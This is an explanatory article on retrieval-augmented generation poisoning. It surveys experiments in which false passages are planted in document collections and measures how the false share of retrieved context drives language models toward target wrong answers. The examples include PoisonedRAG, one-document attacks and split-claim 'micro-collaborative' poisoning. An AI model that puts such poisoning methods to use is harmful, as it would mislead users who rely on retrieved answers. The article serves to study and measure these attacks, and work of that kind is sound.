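# How the share of false passages among retrieved documents affects a language model's answer

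## What is measured when false and true passages are mixed?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages fetched from a document collection. Chatbots that search the web and company assistants that answer from internal files both work this way. The method gives a model facts that were missing from its training text or have changed since. It also exposes the model to errors in the collection, and a search can easily return four pages that state a fact correctly and one that gets it wrong. Many experiments test what a model answers in that situation and how the answer changes as the share of false passages grows. Their results are hard to compare because studies use similar names for different quantities.

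### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method and its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. For each question, a search component scored the passages for relevance and returned the best k, a small number chosen by the designer (5 or 10 in their training runs). The language model read the question with one passage at a time and merged the resulting probabilities to produce an answer. Systems now usually put all k passages into one prompt. The passages that the model reads with the question are called the context.

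A model also has knowledge from its training. Its closed-book answer is the one it gives without any passages. The model can still use this knowledge when passages are present. On one standard question set, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer. Any answer may therefore draw on both the passages and the model's training, which makes it harder to tell which source caused a wrong answer.

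The false passages discussed here assert wrong facts. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of a question about who sings lead in the band Staind. The correct answer is Aaron Lewis, but the attacker wants the model to answer Mike Mushok. A passage deliberately added to the collection to support the wrong answer is a planted passage, and that wrong answer, here Mike Mushok, is its target answer. Prompt injection is a related attack in which the retrieved text contains instructions to the model instead of false evidence. Following those instructions is a different failure from accepting a false claim, and the experiments below concern only false claims.

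False passages also vary in how false they are. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, had a model write confident, encyclopedia-style explanations that contradict the right answer. Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, made small edits to real passages instead. Some edits changed a single year or name, some reversed a claim, some kept the true statements but slanted them, and some invented details such as a committee that never existed. A passage with one altered date still contains much true material, so the same number of false passages can contain different amounts of false information.

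### Four counts behind one percentage

Each passage in a context supports a false answer, supports the true one, or contains nothing about the answer. If there are f, t and s passages of these three kinds, the total is k = f + t + s and the false share is f / k. Quite different contexts can have the same false share.

Two contexts for the Staind question, each with five passages (k = 5), can both have a false share of 20% but differ in how many passages support the true answer. In the first, one passage names Mushok and the other four name Lewis. In the second, one names Mushok, one names Lewis, and three discuss record sales and tour dates without naming a singer. Among the passages that name a singer, one in five is false in the first context and one in two in the second. A reader who counted claims would answer Lewis in the first context and face a tie in the second.

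In real retrieval, the number of true passages varies from question to question. Dahal and Xiong used a poison budget of one planted passage per question for 100 questions from HotpotQA, a set whose questions need facts from more than one article, and retrieved five passages each time. The retrieved passages included all of the known supporting passages for 21 questions, some of them for 57, and none for 22. The target answer appeared in the model's output for 10 of the 21 (48%), 31 of the 57 (54%) and 19 of the 22 (86%). These results suggest that counting only false passages leaves out something important, though they do not isolate the effect of missing true passages, since the questions with missing support may also have been harder.

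Passages that are silent on the answer also affect accuracy, which depends on both s and what those passages are about. Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, gave models questions with every passage needed to answer them, plus a varying number of related passages that did not help. Whenever they removed a passage, they lengthened the remaining ones to keep the total amount of text fixed. Most of the models did better with fewer documents, by 5 to 10% on average, although the researchers had added no false passages. When they used random Wikipedia paragraphs as the unhelpful passages instead, the larger models improved as the number of documents grew.

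Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, chose the number of false documents (0 to 2) and the number of irrelevant ones (0 to 2) separately for each question. But their summary statistics combine the two. On average, 3.84 documents per question support a valid answer and 1.70 are "misinformation and noise", so the share of false documents cannot be calculated from these figures.

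### Swapping passages or adding them

To raise the false share, an experimenter can replace true passages with false ones or add false ones beside them.

In a substitution design, false passages replace correct ones, so the number of passages stays fixed and their length changes little. Yigit-Sert used three passages per question and moved from three correct ones to two correct and one false, then one correct and two false, then three false. Eletter and colleagues used twenty passages and compared a clean list, a list with half the passages corrupted, and a fully corrupted list. But each swap both adds a passage supporting the false answer and removes one supporting the correct answer, so if errors rise, either change could be responsible.

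A condition with two correct passages and one that gives no answer would separate the effect of losing a true passage from the effect of adding a false one. Comparing it with three correct passages shows the first effect, and comparing it with two correct passages and one false one shows the second. The experimenter would still have to choose the filler carefully, because passages that give no answer have effects of their own. A condition with no passages allows a rougher comparison. In experiments by Eletter and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's long answers averaged 75.9 on a factuality score without any passages and 39.9 with a fully corrupted list. The loss of true passages alone can hardly explain a score so far below the one without passages.

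An addition design adds false passages and keeps all the true ones, so a rise in errors can't be due to missing true passages. Wang and colleagues took 200 questions with two valid answers each, kept one supporting document for each valid answer, and added one, two or three documents promoting a false alternative. The false share rose from zero to 33%, 50% and 60%, but the context also grew from two documents to as many as five. A rise in errors might therefore reflect the falsehood, the number of documents or the amount of text. Length is a serious candidate because *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports drops of 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve everything relevant, and the drop persisted when the extra text was mostly whitespace. The natural control is to add passages of the same length that don't contain an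 answer to the question.

A variant of the addition design starts from an empty context. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) asked models contested yes-or-no questions, recorded each model's answer, and then supplied up to ten documents that all argued for the opposite answer. The share of opposing documents therefore stays at 100% while their number rises, which separates the effect of number from that of share. On contested questions, however, the opposing answer is not necessarily false.

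An attack on a system that retrieves a fixed number of passages, k, resembles a substitution design, except that nobody chooses which passage is replaced. A planted passage that reaches the top k displaces the lowest-ranked passage there, which may have been true or irrelevant.

### Scoring the answers

Four outcome measures recur in this literature, under various names.

- Accuracy = questions answered correctly with the context / all questions.
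- Override rate = questions answered correctly closed-book but wrongly with the context / questions answered correctly closed-book.
- Adoption rate = questions on which the model gives the target answer as its own / all questions.
- Flip rate = questions whose answer differs between two contexts / all questions.

A flip is a change of answer caused by adding, removing or reordering passages, so measuring one means comparing answers from two contexts. The invented results below cover ten questions. The clean context has five passages, none false. The mixed context is the same list with one passage swapped for a planted one. "Other wrong" means a wrong answer that is not the target. Where it appears twice in the same row, both entries refer to the same wrong answer.

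| Question | Closed-book | Clean context | Mixed context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | correct | correct | correct |
| 3 | correct | correct | target |
| 4 | correct | correct | target |
| 5 | correct | correct | no answer |
| 6 | correct | other wrong | other wrong |
| 7 | other wrong | correct | correct |
| 8 | other wrong | correct | target |
| 9 | target | target | target |
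| 10 | other wrong | other wrong | target |

Accuracy is 7/10 = 70% with the clean context and 3/10 = 30% with the mixed one. The model answered six questions correctly closed-book and fails on four of those (3, 4, 5 and 6) with the mixed context, so the override rate is 4/6 = 67%. This counts a refusal to answer as a failure; a study that counts refusals separately would find three failures. The adoption rate is 5/10 = 50%, from questions 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10. The flip rate is also 50%, because the answer changes between the clean and the mixed context on questions 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10. Question 5 counts only as a flip because the model drops its answer without giving the target, and question 9 counts only as an adoption because the model gives the target with both contexts.

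Cases like question 9 also occur in real data. In Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA run, 60 of 100 answers contained the target after they planted a passage. For 14 of those 60 questions, the answer had also contained the target with clean retrieval.

The closed-book column is needed to interpret the others. The model fails on seven questions with the mixed context, but it had already failed on three of them (8, 9 and 10) without any context. Without this baseline, the context would seem to have caused all seven failures. Overall accuracy can also hide changes in both directions. It rises from 60% closed-book to 70% with the clean context, a net gain of one question, because the passages corrected two wrong answers and made one correct answer wrong.

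A test of mixed passages also needs a baseline with only correct passages, because a model may abandon a correct answer even when no falsehood has been planted. Yigit-Sert tested GPT-4o on 100 questions, 74 of which it answered correctly closed-book. Three false passages overrode 42 of those 74 answers (a rate of 0.568), and three supposedly correct passages overrode 28 (0.378). The override rate without planted falsehoods was therefore about two-thirds of the rate at full poisoning. The supposedly correct passages came from an automatic Wikipedia search, and Yigit-Sert suggests that noise or incomplete evidence in them is one likely cause. Some of them may not have contained the answer.

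Chance probably also plays a part. A model that is unsure of a fact may answer correctly once and incorrectly the next time, even without passages. A study that selects questions the model answered correctly once will therefore count some of these later errors as overrides. For this reason, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the baseline-conditioned rate in *RAG-Stress* as a measure of changed behaviour and make no claim about stable knowledge.

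Their measure is stricter than the override rate. It is the share of questions answered correctly closed-book on which the model then gives the target and not the true answer. In the invented table that is 2/6 = 33%, half the override rate from the same answers. Zhou and colleagues also warn against subtracting such a rate from accuracy, because the rate's denominator is the number of closed-book successes and accuracy's is the number of all questions. The rate's denominator also differs between models, so comparisons need care. On 1,000 English medical exam questions, GPT-5.6 answered 912 correctly closed-book and the much smaller Mistral-7B answered 541, so each model's rate describes a different set of questions.

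Flip measures also have a selection problem. Naphade reports a flip threshold, the smallest number of opposing documents that reverses a model's answer, averaged only over the questions on which the answer reverses. With distinct opposing documents, Llama-3.1-70B had the lowest threshold of four models, 1.27 documents, even though it changed its answer least often, with a flip rate of 62.9%.

### Mentioning the target and endorsing it

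One way to score adoption is to search the model's answer for the target string, the exact words of the false answer. *InceptionRAG* (2026) counts an attack as successful in this way, and also searches for a list of paraphrases to catch reworded targets. The paraphrases reduce misses, but they don't prevent a correct answer from being counted as a successful attack. For example, a model might answer that one passage names Mike Mushok as Staind's singer, but that the singer is Aaron Lewis. That answer is correct but contains the target string. Models that openly discuss conflicting passages write sentences like this quite often, and the gap between scoring by string match and scoring by what the answer asserts can be wide enough to change which defence looks best.

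*Architecture Matters* (2026) is stricter and counts an attack as successful only if a second language model judges that the response conveys the target answer and does not also give the correct one. Zhou and colleagues kept string matching but excluded any answer that also matched the correct one. They also asked for a short phrase with no explanation, which leaves less room for mentioning the target in passing. Human readers confirmed 143 of 150 outputs that the matcher had labelled as giving only the target.

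Using a model to judge answers introduces errors. Dahal and Xiong had people check a sample of their judge's labels, deliberately weighted towards difficult cases. The judge decided whether the answer endorsed the target in 69 of 95 cases and left the other 26 undecided. The human label agreed with 64 of the 69 decisions. An adoption rate from such a judge can therefore understate how often the model adopted the falsehood, unless the study also reports the undecided answers.

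## How fast do wrong answers rise as the false share grows?

A dose-response curve plots the rate of wrong or target answers against the number or share of false passages. To draw one, an experimenter sets the mixture by hand and asks the same questions at each setting. Yigit-Sert tested four false shares and found that errors rose slowly. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six shares on the same two models and a third, and found that a single false passage among five caused much of the total rise in errors. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because a given percentage of false passages meant different things in the two experiments.

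### Three passages, four mixtures

Yigit-Sert took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. To get the correct passages, Yigit-Sert searched Wikipedia using each question and its correct answer as the query, then kept the first three or four sentences of the best matches. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the false passages. Yigit-Sert instructed the model answering the questions to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted, and judged every answer by hand. The table gives the override rates.

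| False passages out of three | GPT-4o: rate | GPT-4o: questions | Llama-3.1-8B: rate | Llama-3.1-8B: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.378 | 28 of 74 | 0.417 | 20 of 48 |
| 1 | 0.419 | 31 of 74 | 0.479 | 23 of 48 |
| 2 | 0.459 | 34 of 74 | 0.583 | 28 of 48 |
| 3 | 0.568 | 42 of 74 | 0.563 | 27 of 48 |

Yigit-Sert published the rates, and multiplying them by the number of questions gives the counts. According to the paper, Llama answered 49 questions correctly without retrieved documents, but the four rates give whole numbers of questions only if that total is 48.

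Each additional false passage changes the number of correct answers only slightly. GPT-4o loses a net three correct answers with the first false passage, three more with the second and eight more with the third. Llama loses three, then five, then regains one. A net loss of three can't be distinguished from chance. Even if only three answers changed, all from right to wrong, a fair coin would give three identical results a quarter of the time (p = 0.25), and any changes in the other direction would weaken the evidence further. Llama's loss of five gives p = 0.06 at best. Only GPT-4o's loss of eight could pass the usual 0.05 level, and only if no more than two answers went from wrong to right.

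The lack of a rise in Llama's wrong answers at the last step therefore doesn't show that the model recovers when all the passages are false. A difference of one question could easily be due to chance. Two false passages may also have already overturned nearly every answer that false passages could overturn. With all three passages false, Llama still answered 21 of its 48 questions correctly (44%), and GPT-4o answered 32 of its 74 (43%).

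Yigit-Sert also plotted accuracy over all 100 questions against the false share, calling the plot the Poison Ratio Curve, and applied Cochran's Q test to the four conditions. The test rejected the hypothesis that accuracy was the same in all four, for both GPT-4o (p = 0.004) and Llama (p = 0.0027). This supports the claim that the mix of passages affects accuracy. But because the test does not account for the order of the conditions, it does not establish that errors rise at every step, or what shape the rise has.

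The high error rate with clean passages also flattens the curve. All the planted falsehoods together raise the error rate by only 19 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15 for Llama. If many of the clean passages did not contain the answer, replacing one of those with a false passage removed no support for the correct answer. In that case, when a third of all the passages were false, they could have made up as much as 100% of the passages that state an answer.

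### Do the wrong answers become more confident?

Yigit-Sert rated each answer's wording as hedged (0), neutral (1) or definite (2), and compared the average rating of wrong answers in each condition with the average when the passages were clean. With one false passage, the average was 1.165 higher for GPT-4o and 0.873 higher for Llama. With three, it was 1.607 higher for GPT-4o and 1.591 higher for Llama. The paper gives no figure for two false passages.

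The average rating of GPT-4o's wrong answers rose by 1.607 on a scale that ends at 2, so it was at most 0.39 with clean passages. At least 17 of those 28 answers therefore got the lowest rating. Yigit-Sert counted an answer as incorrect if it failed to express the right fact, so a cautious non-answer would count as incorrect. With three false passages, the same arithmetic shows that at least 34 of the 42 wrong answers got more than the lowest rating.

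Overrides grew by half, from 28 to 42, but wrong answers stated without hedging at least tripled, from at most 11 to at least 34. The clean passages mostly made GPT-4o unsure of things it had known, while the false ones made it assert something untrue. A curve of the adoption rate would probably have been much steeper than the published override curve.

Whether confidence grows depends on this unusual baseline. The better-supported claim is that confidence drops little, if at all, when false passages make answers worse, so an answer's tone gives readers little warning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, asked two models of about 8 billion parameters to state their confidence as a percentage, given either a single correct passage or the same passage plus two false ones. With the false passages added, stated confidence stayed similar but matched accuracy less closely. He (2026), in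 *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, planted false values in a system that answers questions about UK building rules. Accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points, while the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points. On biomedical questions, *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) likewise reports that incorrect evidence sharply degraded both accuracy and calibration in six models.

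### Line, threshold or S-curve

Wrong answers could rise with the false share in several ways. The rise could be linear, so that each extra false passage adds the same number of wrong answers. There could be a threshold, most naturally a majority, so that answers stay the same until the false share reaches it and then switch. The rise could also follow an S-curve, which is a more gradual threshold, with little change at low and high shares and fast change in between. Or errors could saturate early, so that the first false passage causes most of the increase and later ones add little.

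A straight line and a majority threshold can both be drawn through the end points of Yigit-Sert's data and compared with the results for the two mixtures in between.

| Overridden answers | 0 false | 1 false | 2 false | 3 false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, observed | 28 | 31 | 34 | 42 |
| GPT-4o, straight line | 28 | 32.7 | 37.3 | 42 |
| GPT-4o, majority threshold | 28 | 28 | 42 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, observed | 20 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
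| Llama-3.1-8B, straight line | 20 | 22.3 | 24.7 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, majority threshold | 20 | 20 | 27 | 27 |

GPT-4o fits the line better. It misses the line by at most 3.3 questions and the threshold by 8. For Llama the largest misses are 3.3 and 3, so the data do not favour either shape. An S-curve can't be tested at all with four points. Its usual formula is

e(p) = L + (U − L) / (1 + exp(−s(p − m))),

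where p is the false share, e(p) the error rate, L and U the lower and upper levels, m the midpoint and s the steepness. That makes four adjustable numbers for four observations.

An average can also hide sharp changes in single questions. In one of Yigit-Sert's examples, the answer to a question about the number of neurons in the human brain was 86 billion with clean passages and 97 billion once two of the three were false. For a question about a Republican politician named Donald, the answer remained Rumsfeld with two false passages and became Trump with three. The answer that Harvard is older than Newton's laws of motion stayed the same in every condition shown. If each question's answer changes abruptly at its own false share, and these shares are spread evenly, the average follows a straight line even though no single answer changes gradually. Distinguishing this from a gradual loss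 of reliability would require repeated runs of every question at every share.

### Six shares instead of four

Zhou, Lee and colleagues were testing a defence, but their undefended baseline gives a more detailed curve of accuracy against the number of false passages planted. They planted between zero and five per question in a system that retrieves five passages. The table gives accuracy averaged over three standard question sets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO.

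| Planted passages as a share of the five retrieved | GPT-4o | Mistral-Nemo-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 76% | 74% |
| 20% | 58% | 41% | 27% |
| 40% | 52% | 28% | 5% |
| 60% | 40% | 16% | 5% |
| 80% | 36% | 10% | 2% |
| 100% | 19% | 6% | 2% |

Llama loses 47 of its 72 points at the first step and almost all of the rest at the second. Mistral shows a milder version of the same pattern. GPT-4o loses 61 points in total, in steps of 21, 6, 12, 4 and 17, whereas a straight line would lose about 12 per step. Its largest losses come when the first false passage is added and when the last genuine one is removed, while an S-curve centred on one half would have its largest losses in the middle. The pattern varies with the questions, though. On MS MARCO alone, GPT-4o's losses are 14, 8, 8, 8 and 14 points, which is fairly close to a straight line.

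These results contradict a simple majority threshold at half of the retrieved passages, since all three models lose a great deal of accuracy when only one passage in five is false. A majority threshold among only the passages that state an answer is harder to rule out. Zhou, Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which roughly 70% of retrieved passages did not directly contain the true answer. If that figure applied here, about 1.2 of the four genuine passages left beside one planted passage would state the true answer. When 20% of all retrieved passages are false, the false share among those that state an answer would then be 1 / 2.2, or 45%. When 40% are false, it would be 2 / 2.9, or 69%. Llama's collapse between zero and two planted passages might then be a response to false passages becoming the majority of those that state an answer.

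The planted passages also differed, because they came from an attack called PoisonedRAG, which joins the text of the question to a false passage written by a language model. That makes them easier to retrieve than the genuine passages, and probably also makes them look more like direct answers. Yigit-Sert's false passages had the tone of an encyclopedia, and the prompt warned of conflict. Any of these differences could partly explain why the same Llama model had a net loss of three answers out of 48 in one study and a fall of 47 percentage points in the other. The percentages in the table also describe what the attacker put into the collection, and some planted passages may never have reached the top five.

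### A curve that bends the other way

In *RbFT*, Tu, Su and colleagues (2025) ran a larger substitution experiment on two small models, using 3,000 questions with five retrieved passages each. They replaced passages with false ones at a set probability. A language model wrote the false passages by rewriting the originals to swap the right answer for a wrong one. At replacement probabilities of 0%, 40% and 100%, Llama-3.2-3B gave exactly the right answer to 43.8%, 32.8% and 9.0% of the questions. Qwen2.5-3B scored 41.8%, 30.4% and 8.9%.

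Here the decline steepens, with Llama losing 2.8 points for every ten points of replacement up to 40%, and 4.0 after that. One likely reason is that rewriting a passage that never contained the answer doesn't make it support a false one, so the share of passages supporting a false answer is lower than the share replaced. In the study by Zhou, Lee and colleagues, by contrast, every planted passage supported a false answer.

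Random replacement also makes any sudden change at a threshold look gradual. At a replacement probability of 40%, an average of two passages out of five are replaced, but about 32% of contexts contain three or more replaced passages. A model that always followed the majority would therefore show 32% of its total decline at this point, while a linear decline would reach 40%. Llama's figure is 32% and Qwen's is 35%. These results are compatible with majority-following, but also with a slight curve unrelated to majorities.

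Tu and colleagues also ran a control that most substitution designs lack, replacing passages with irrelevant ones instead of false ones. At 40% replacement, Llama scored 38.3% and Qwen 36.4% with the irrelevant passages. These were drops of 5.5 and 5.4 points, compared with 11.0 and 11.4 when the replacements were false. About half of the loss at that level therefore came with the removal of genuine passages, and the falsehoods account for the rest. At full replacement, Llama scored 7.1% with irrelevant passages and 9.0% with false ones, while Qwen scored 12.4% and 8.9%. Both models did better with no passages, at 26.5% and 20.8%. Because irrelevant passages can bring accuracy nearly as low as false ones, accuracy near full replacement may be a poor measure of the effect of falsehoods, and the adoption rate is a better one.

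Together, the experiments rule out a single curve for all models and collections. They also suggest that false passages can do harm before they form a majority of the context. They can't show whether wrong answers rise along a line or an S-curve for a given model, because the number of passages that state the true answer varies from question to question. A better test would use perhaps ten passages, each checked by a person to confirm that it states either the true or the false answer, and would replace true passages with false ones one at a time. It would also need more questions than Yigit-Sert used. If 15% of the answers changed between correct and incorrect from one step to the next, detecting a net difference of five percentage points with 80% probability would take about 470 questions.

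### False documents beside true ones

Addition designs avoid part of this problem because they leave the true passages in place. Wang and colleagues' RAMDocs dataset contains 500 questions about names that several people or things share. "When was Michael Jordan born?" has one correct answer for the basketball player and another for the professor. Each question has one to three valid answers, each supported by one to three documents, and may also come with false or irrelevant documents. A response counts as correct only if it gives every valid answer and no false one. With all the documents in one prompt, Llama-3.3-70B answered 32.6% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o-mini 25.0% and Qwen2.5-72B 20.6%.

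Two smaller experiments on Llama-3.3-70B, with 200 questions each, separate the effect of imbalance from that of falsehood. In the first, every document was true. One valid answer always had a single supporting document, while support for the other grew from one document to three. Accuracy fell by up to 8%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model favouring the better-supported answer and leaving out the other. The second is the addition design described earlier, with one document for each valid answer and up to three false ones. There accuracy fell by 46%. (The debate method that Wang and colleagues propose lost accuracy as well, though it stayed ahead.)

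The first experiment works as a rough control for the second. Adding two true documents lengthened the context from two documents to four and lowered the score by at most 8%, so added length is unlikely to explain most of a 46% fall. But the scoring makes this task unusually sensitive to falsehood. Because several people can be named Michael Jordan, a model may list a false third birth year as a third person's. It then fails the question even if it also gives both correct answers. In a question with one answer, the false claim would have to replace the true one to cause a failure.

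In He's building-rules experiment, the attack succeeded more often as the number of planted passages per question rose from one to five, even though the system always retrieved the planted passage when there was only one. With five, the false value replaced the right one in 33 of 150 answers (22%). This rate is low compared with Zhou, Lee and colleagues' results for a similar number of planted passages, but the experiment used a stricter measure of success, which excluded refusals and any answer containing the correct value.

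A single false document can still mislead newer models. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report. They ran two open-source agents with each of three models, including DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, and also tested Gemini Deep Research. On 100 research tasks, one misleading document raised the average share of reports that endorsed its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. Adding more misleading documents did not consistently raise it further.

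That looks like the most extreme case of early saturation, since each search returned ten results by default. The type of falsehood may explain it. Some of the false conclusions contradicted authoritative evidence, but others concerned a method, event or result that does not exist. Genuine sources rarely mention such things, even to deny them, so the planted document may have been the only one the agent read on the point, with no true passage to contradict it. Zhu and colleagues had screened the documents with five models, all of which classified them as misleading when asked to check them directly. Three of the five were the models running the open-source agents, so those agents adopted claims that their own models could identify as false when asked to check.

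### Misleading posts that nobody planted

All the false passages so far came from experimenters. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) instead built a dataset, RAGuard, from existing Reddit discussions. It contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, each rated true or false by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and 16,331 posts found by searching for those claims. Some posts mislead by framing or omission and contain no plainly false sentence.

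All eight models judged the claims less accurately with retrieved posts than with none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 74.5% with no posts to 70.1% with one and 68.6% with five. GPT-4o fell from 67.3% to 64.8% and 65.9%, respectively, and the reasoning model o4-mini fell from 63.7% to 62.8% and 63.1%. Most of these losses were modest, but DeepSeek R1 dropped from 70.0% to 57.8% with five posts. The prompts warned that the context might be unrelated or factually incorrect.

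Comparing one retrieved post with five gives a rough test of how the amount of misleading material affects answers. The chance that at least one post was misleading rose from 21.3% to 44.8%, yet four models did worse with five posts and the other four did better. The number of misleading posts again explains only part of the result, because a longer list also brings in more posts that support the right verdict.

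Zeng and colleagues labelled a post misleading if GPT-4 judged the claim wrongly when shown only that post. Of the posts, 11% were misleading, 16% supporting and 73% unrelated. When the models saw only misleading posts, their accuracy ranged from 26.9% to 46.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Selection accounts for part of this, since Zeng and colleagues had picked the posts because they misled a language model. But the labels were not specific to GPT-4, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels largely matched them and Gemini 1.5 Flash's matched moderately well.

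The comparison between ordinary retrieval and no retrieval is the stronger result because it does not depend on those labels. The result is still specific to the collection, which consisted of Reddit posts, a poor source for checking political claims, and included no reference articles with the correct verdict. Any response other than "true" or "false" counted as an error, so some of the loss in accuracy may come from models that declined to decide. In a comparison on 64 claims, two people without special political knowledge judged more accurately after reading the posts, while the language models judged less accurately. The posts therefore contained some usable information, at least for readers who could discount the rest.

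## How much of the context do a few planted documents fill?

Five planted passages can fill an entire context even when the collection holds millions of genuine ones. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the mixture of true and false passages, but in a working system the search step determines it. The false share of the context can then be many thousands of times the false share of the collection.

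### The arithmetic of the top k

The search step ranks passages by similarity to the question, so a planted passage competes only with the few genuine passages on the same point. Articles about other subjects score low, so adding a million of them shrinks the planted share of the collection but hardly changes the ranking for this question.

Let b be the poison budget, M the number of genuine passages in the collection, and r the fraction of the planted passages that the search returns. Then

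planted share of the collection = b / (M + b),

planted share of the context = r × b / k.

The second formula does not include the size of the collection, which matters only if the extra passages include close competitors that lower r. With a budget of five planted passages, all retrieved (r = 1), the planted share depends only on k.

| Passages retrieved (k) | Planted | Genuine | Planted share |
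|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 50 | 5 | 45 | 10% |

The five planted passages in the last row are only 10% of the total, but they can be half of the passages that state an answer if only five of the 45 genuine ones state the true answer.

### Varying the budget and k

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured these effects in *PoisonedRAG*, which introduced the attack that Zhou, Lee and colleagues later used for their six-step curve. They used the question sets Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, whose collections hold 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. They planted five passages for each of 100 questions per set, and the system retrieved five passages per question. In the smallest collection, five passages are 0.00019% of the texts. If the search had picked five texts at random, the chance of getting at least one planted text would have been about 1 in 107,000.

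The search returned an average of 4.8 of the five planted passages on Natural Questions, all five on HotpotQA and about 4.5 on MS MARCO, so planted passages made up 96%, 100% and 89% of the context. PaLM 2, then a leading Google model, gave the target answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Without planted passages, it had answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly. Because the contexts with planted passages contained almost no genuine text, these results are weak evidence of how a model weighs true passages against false ones.

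Zou and colleagues also repeated the test on a Wikipedia collection of 21 million texts, about eight times the size of the Natural Questions collection. For the Natural Questions items, planted documents made up 95% of the context, almost the same share as before, and the attack succeeded on 95% of the items. This fits the formula, which does not directly include the size of the collection.

False passages can take up much of the context even when they are not adapted to the search step. When Zou and colleagues planted such passages, the passages filled an average of 2.4 of the five places on Natural Questions, 1.8 on MS MARCO and nearly all five on HotpotQA. The model gave the target answer on 69%, 57% and 100% of the questions, respectively. Planted texts that matched the question but made no false claim filled all five places, but they produced the target answer on only 2% to 6% of the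 questions.

They then varied the budget and k separately. With k fixed at 5, success rose as the budget grew to five and stayed high after that, since planted passages already filled the available places. With the budget fixed at five, success was high for k up to 5 and fell as k grew beyond 5. The search still returned nearly all the planted passages at larger k, but genuine passages filled the additional places.

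### What later work changed

An attack's success depends on how many genuine passages compete with the planted ones. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that most attacks succeeded much less often on expanded collections, which contained more texts giving the correct answer, in more varied wording. Attacks designed around individual planted texts still had high success rates.

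*One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes an attack that succeeds with a single planted document, even in large collections and on questions that need several facts. One document among five is only 20% of the context, so such an attack can't work by filling most of the context.

The evidence on collection size is also more mixed than the Wikipedia result suggests. The building-regulations study by He, discussed below, cites Lin's (2026) student reproduction of the attack, in which success fell as the collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. One possible reason is that the added documents were about the same subjects as the questions, which would have given the planted text more competition.

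The effect of k is harder to predict when the budget is one planted document. A longer list makes the document more likely to get in, but its share of the context falls from 50% at k = 2 to 20% at k = 5. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested k = 2, 3 and 5 across 432 configurations of a system. They used 100 matched pairs of questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO and wrote one false passage per question. Compared with k = 2, a planted passage reached the context 4.2 percentage points more often at k = 3 and 9.2 points more often at k = 5, averaged over the other settings. The effect on answers was less clear. Target answers often became more common as k grew when the search step was weak, but k was not among the five strongest influences on attack success.

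Pereira and colleagues also tried splitting the documents into pieces of 512 or 768 tokens (words or parts of words), with overlaps of 64 or 100 tokens between neighbouring pieces. Neither the length nor the overlap made a consistent difference to retrieval or answers. The planted text was a single paragraph, which would probably fit into one piece at either length, so the comparison was unlikely to show any effect on the planted text.

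Their test of a second database bears more directly on the false share. Adding a clean copy of the same collection lowered the rate of target answers by 4.4 points. Poisoning that copy too raised the rate by 6.2 points, to 1.8 points above the rate for a single poisoned database. Doubling both the true and the false material therefore changed the rate little, as one would expect if the balance between them matters more than the amount.

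A larger k helps the attacker more clearly when no single document carries the whole false claim. In the follow-up *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) spread each claim over five documents that looked harmless individually. A context of two passages can hold at most two of the five, and they report that raising k made the pieces more likely to appear together.

### A stress test of the search step

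All these experiments judge an attack at least partly by the model's answers. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines only what the search returns. It uses 300 questions on SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific documents, and 323 on NFCorpus, which has 3,633 documents. For one question at a time, it adds five documents that closely match the question, making up 0.10% of SciFact or 0.14% of NFCorpus.

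The hybrid retriever combines a ranking based on shared words with one based on broader patterns of word use. On average, planted documents filled 5.00 of its top ten places on SciFact and 4.22 on NFCorpus. On SciFact, they made up 0.10% of the collection but 50% of the top ten, a share about 500 times as large. With a small neural retriever, which compares numerical representations of the texts, at least one planted document reached the top ten for 100% of SciFact questions and 98.8% of NFCorpus questions.

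Sung and colleagues summarise the damage with a reliability score, the share of questions for which the top ten results include at least one relevant document and no planted one. For the hybrid retriever, the score fell from 0.663 to 0 on SciFact and from 0.622 to 0.006 on NFCorpus.

The score reaches zero as soon as every list contains one planted document, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean that all the good evidence is lost. The table separates these two conditions for SciFact.

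| Planted documents per question | Questions with a planted document in the top ten | Questions with a relevant document in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 64.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 59.3% |
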